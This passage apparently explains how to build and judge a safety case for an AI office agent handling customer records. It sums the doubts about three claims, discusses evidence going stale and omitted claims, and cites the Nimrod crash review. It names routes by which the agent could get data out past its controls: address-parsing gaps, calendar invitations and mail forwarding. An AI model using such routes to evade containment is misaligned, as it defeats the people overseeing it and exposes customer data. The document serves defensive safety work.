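| The gateway delivers mail only to listed colleagues | A machine-checked proof | The mail server reads an unusual address differently from the gateway | 0.1% |
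| The agent has no other way to send data out | Two weeks of attempts by hired testers | The testers overlooked calendar invitations | 2% |
| Listed colleagues don't pass records on | The judgement of the head of security | A colleague's mailbox forwards everything to a private account | 5% |

The chance that at least one claim is false is at most the sum of the doubts, 7.1%, even if the claims are related. If a record gets out 10% of the time when a claim is false, the risk is at most 0.71%, so the company meets its target. Improving the proof could lower this risk by at most 0.01 percentage points. Checking everybody's forwarding settings takes an afternoon and could lower it by up to half a percentage point.

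The three kinds of evidence also go out of date for different reasons. If the company replaces the agent with a newer model, the proof about the gateway still applies, because it holds for any agent. The testers' result may not, because a more capable agent might find a route they missed. The head of security's opinion needs reviewing whenever the list of colleagues changes.

The most serious mistake in a safety case may be to leave out a claim because nobody thought of it. This safety case covers only records that leave the company, so all three of its claims could be true even if the agent deleted the whole customer database. Adding up the doubts about each claim can't reveal such an omission, because the total includes only the claims that someone wrote down.

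People can also write a safety case without really asking whether the system is safe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft's safety case had been completed the year before. An official review led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that the document was full of errors and had missed the danger that caused the fire. Many of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for thirty years.

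AI developers face the same temptation when they write a safety case for a product they have already decided to release. An independent reviewer would reduce that temptation if they had the right to delay the release and a reason to look for false claims. For the office agent, the reviewer could rerun the proof checker remotely, but would have to visit the company to find out where its employees' mail goes.
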